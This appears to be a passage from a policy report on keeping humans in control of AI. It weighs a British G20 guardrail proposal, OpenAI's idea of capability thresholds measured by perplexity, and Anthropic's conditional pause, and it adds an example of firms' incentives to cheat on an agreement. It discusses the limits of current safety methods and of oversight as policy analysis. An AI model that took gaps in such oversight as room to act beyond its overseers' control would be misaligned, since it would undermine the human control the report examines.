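On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

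The first guardrail is close to this report's definition of meaningful control, which covers aims, noticing and refusal. So Burnham is asking for much more than for a person to be present. He also partly answers the question of whose control he means, since he wants elected governments to shape AI's future.

But the guardrails are aims for a negotiation, and so far they give no reviewer any time or authority. Britain's AI Security Institute, which will publish details of proposed international standards, also doubts that anyone can meet the first guardrail for much stronger AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Countries that took the guardrail literally would have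 to hold back some of those systems, while a looser reading would let them comply by providing a stop button and a person to watch over it.

#### Altman and Brockman's limits

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

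They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Constantin adds that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

This proposal deals mainly with overseers' knowledge. They have a better chance of understanding what they approve if AI stays close enough to human ability. But a perplexity score measures only the model, so somebody would still have to test whether people can follow the work of a model with a given score. The proposal also gives nobody outside the companies the power to refuse, because it doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the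 rules.

Downes describes a limit that moves only after a convincing demonstration of safety as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since such a limit could hold back development for years. But he may well be right if each company judges its own demonstration.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also praises competition for giving people choices and helping prevent concentrated power. But competition also put OpenAI at a disadvantage when it paused in September, which is why the company wants shared rules. A workable agreement would have to limit how fast companies advance without letting a few of them divide up the market.

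#### Anthropic's conditional slowdown

Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

The automation-race model shows why verification matters. Suppose five of the seven firms agree to automate at a rate of 45 percent, which maximises their combined profit, while the two outsiders stay at 65 percent. Each member's extra profit rises from $1.63 to $3.63, while each outsider makes $6.63. A member that secretly went back to 65 percent would make $5.63, so every member has an incentive to cheat even though everyone gains from the agreement.

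In that model, even a partial agreement leaves everyone better off, but Anthropic worries that a partial slowdown in AI development could make everyone less safe by letting the least cautious developers catch up. It adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the verification systems for weapons treaties took decades to build. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who leads.

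A slowdown would give society time, the one thing missing from the European lists, but it wouldn't give the individual reviewer any more of it. Governments could use the time to finish their standards, and researchers could look for better ways to check AI's work. Firms could also use it to remove more people from decisions, since a pause in developing new models wouldn't stop anyone from using the existing ones. A lender, for example, could still replace its last loan officer. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improves beyond its mid-2026 level, because a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.
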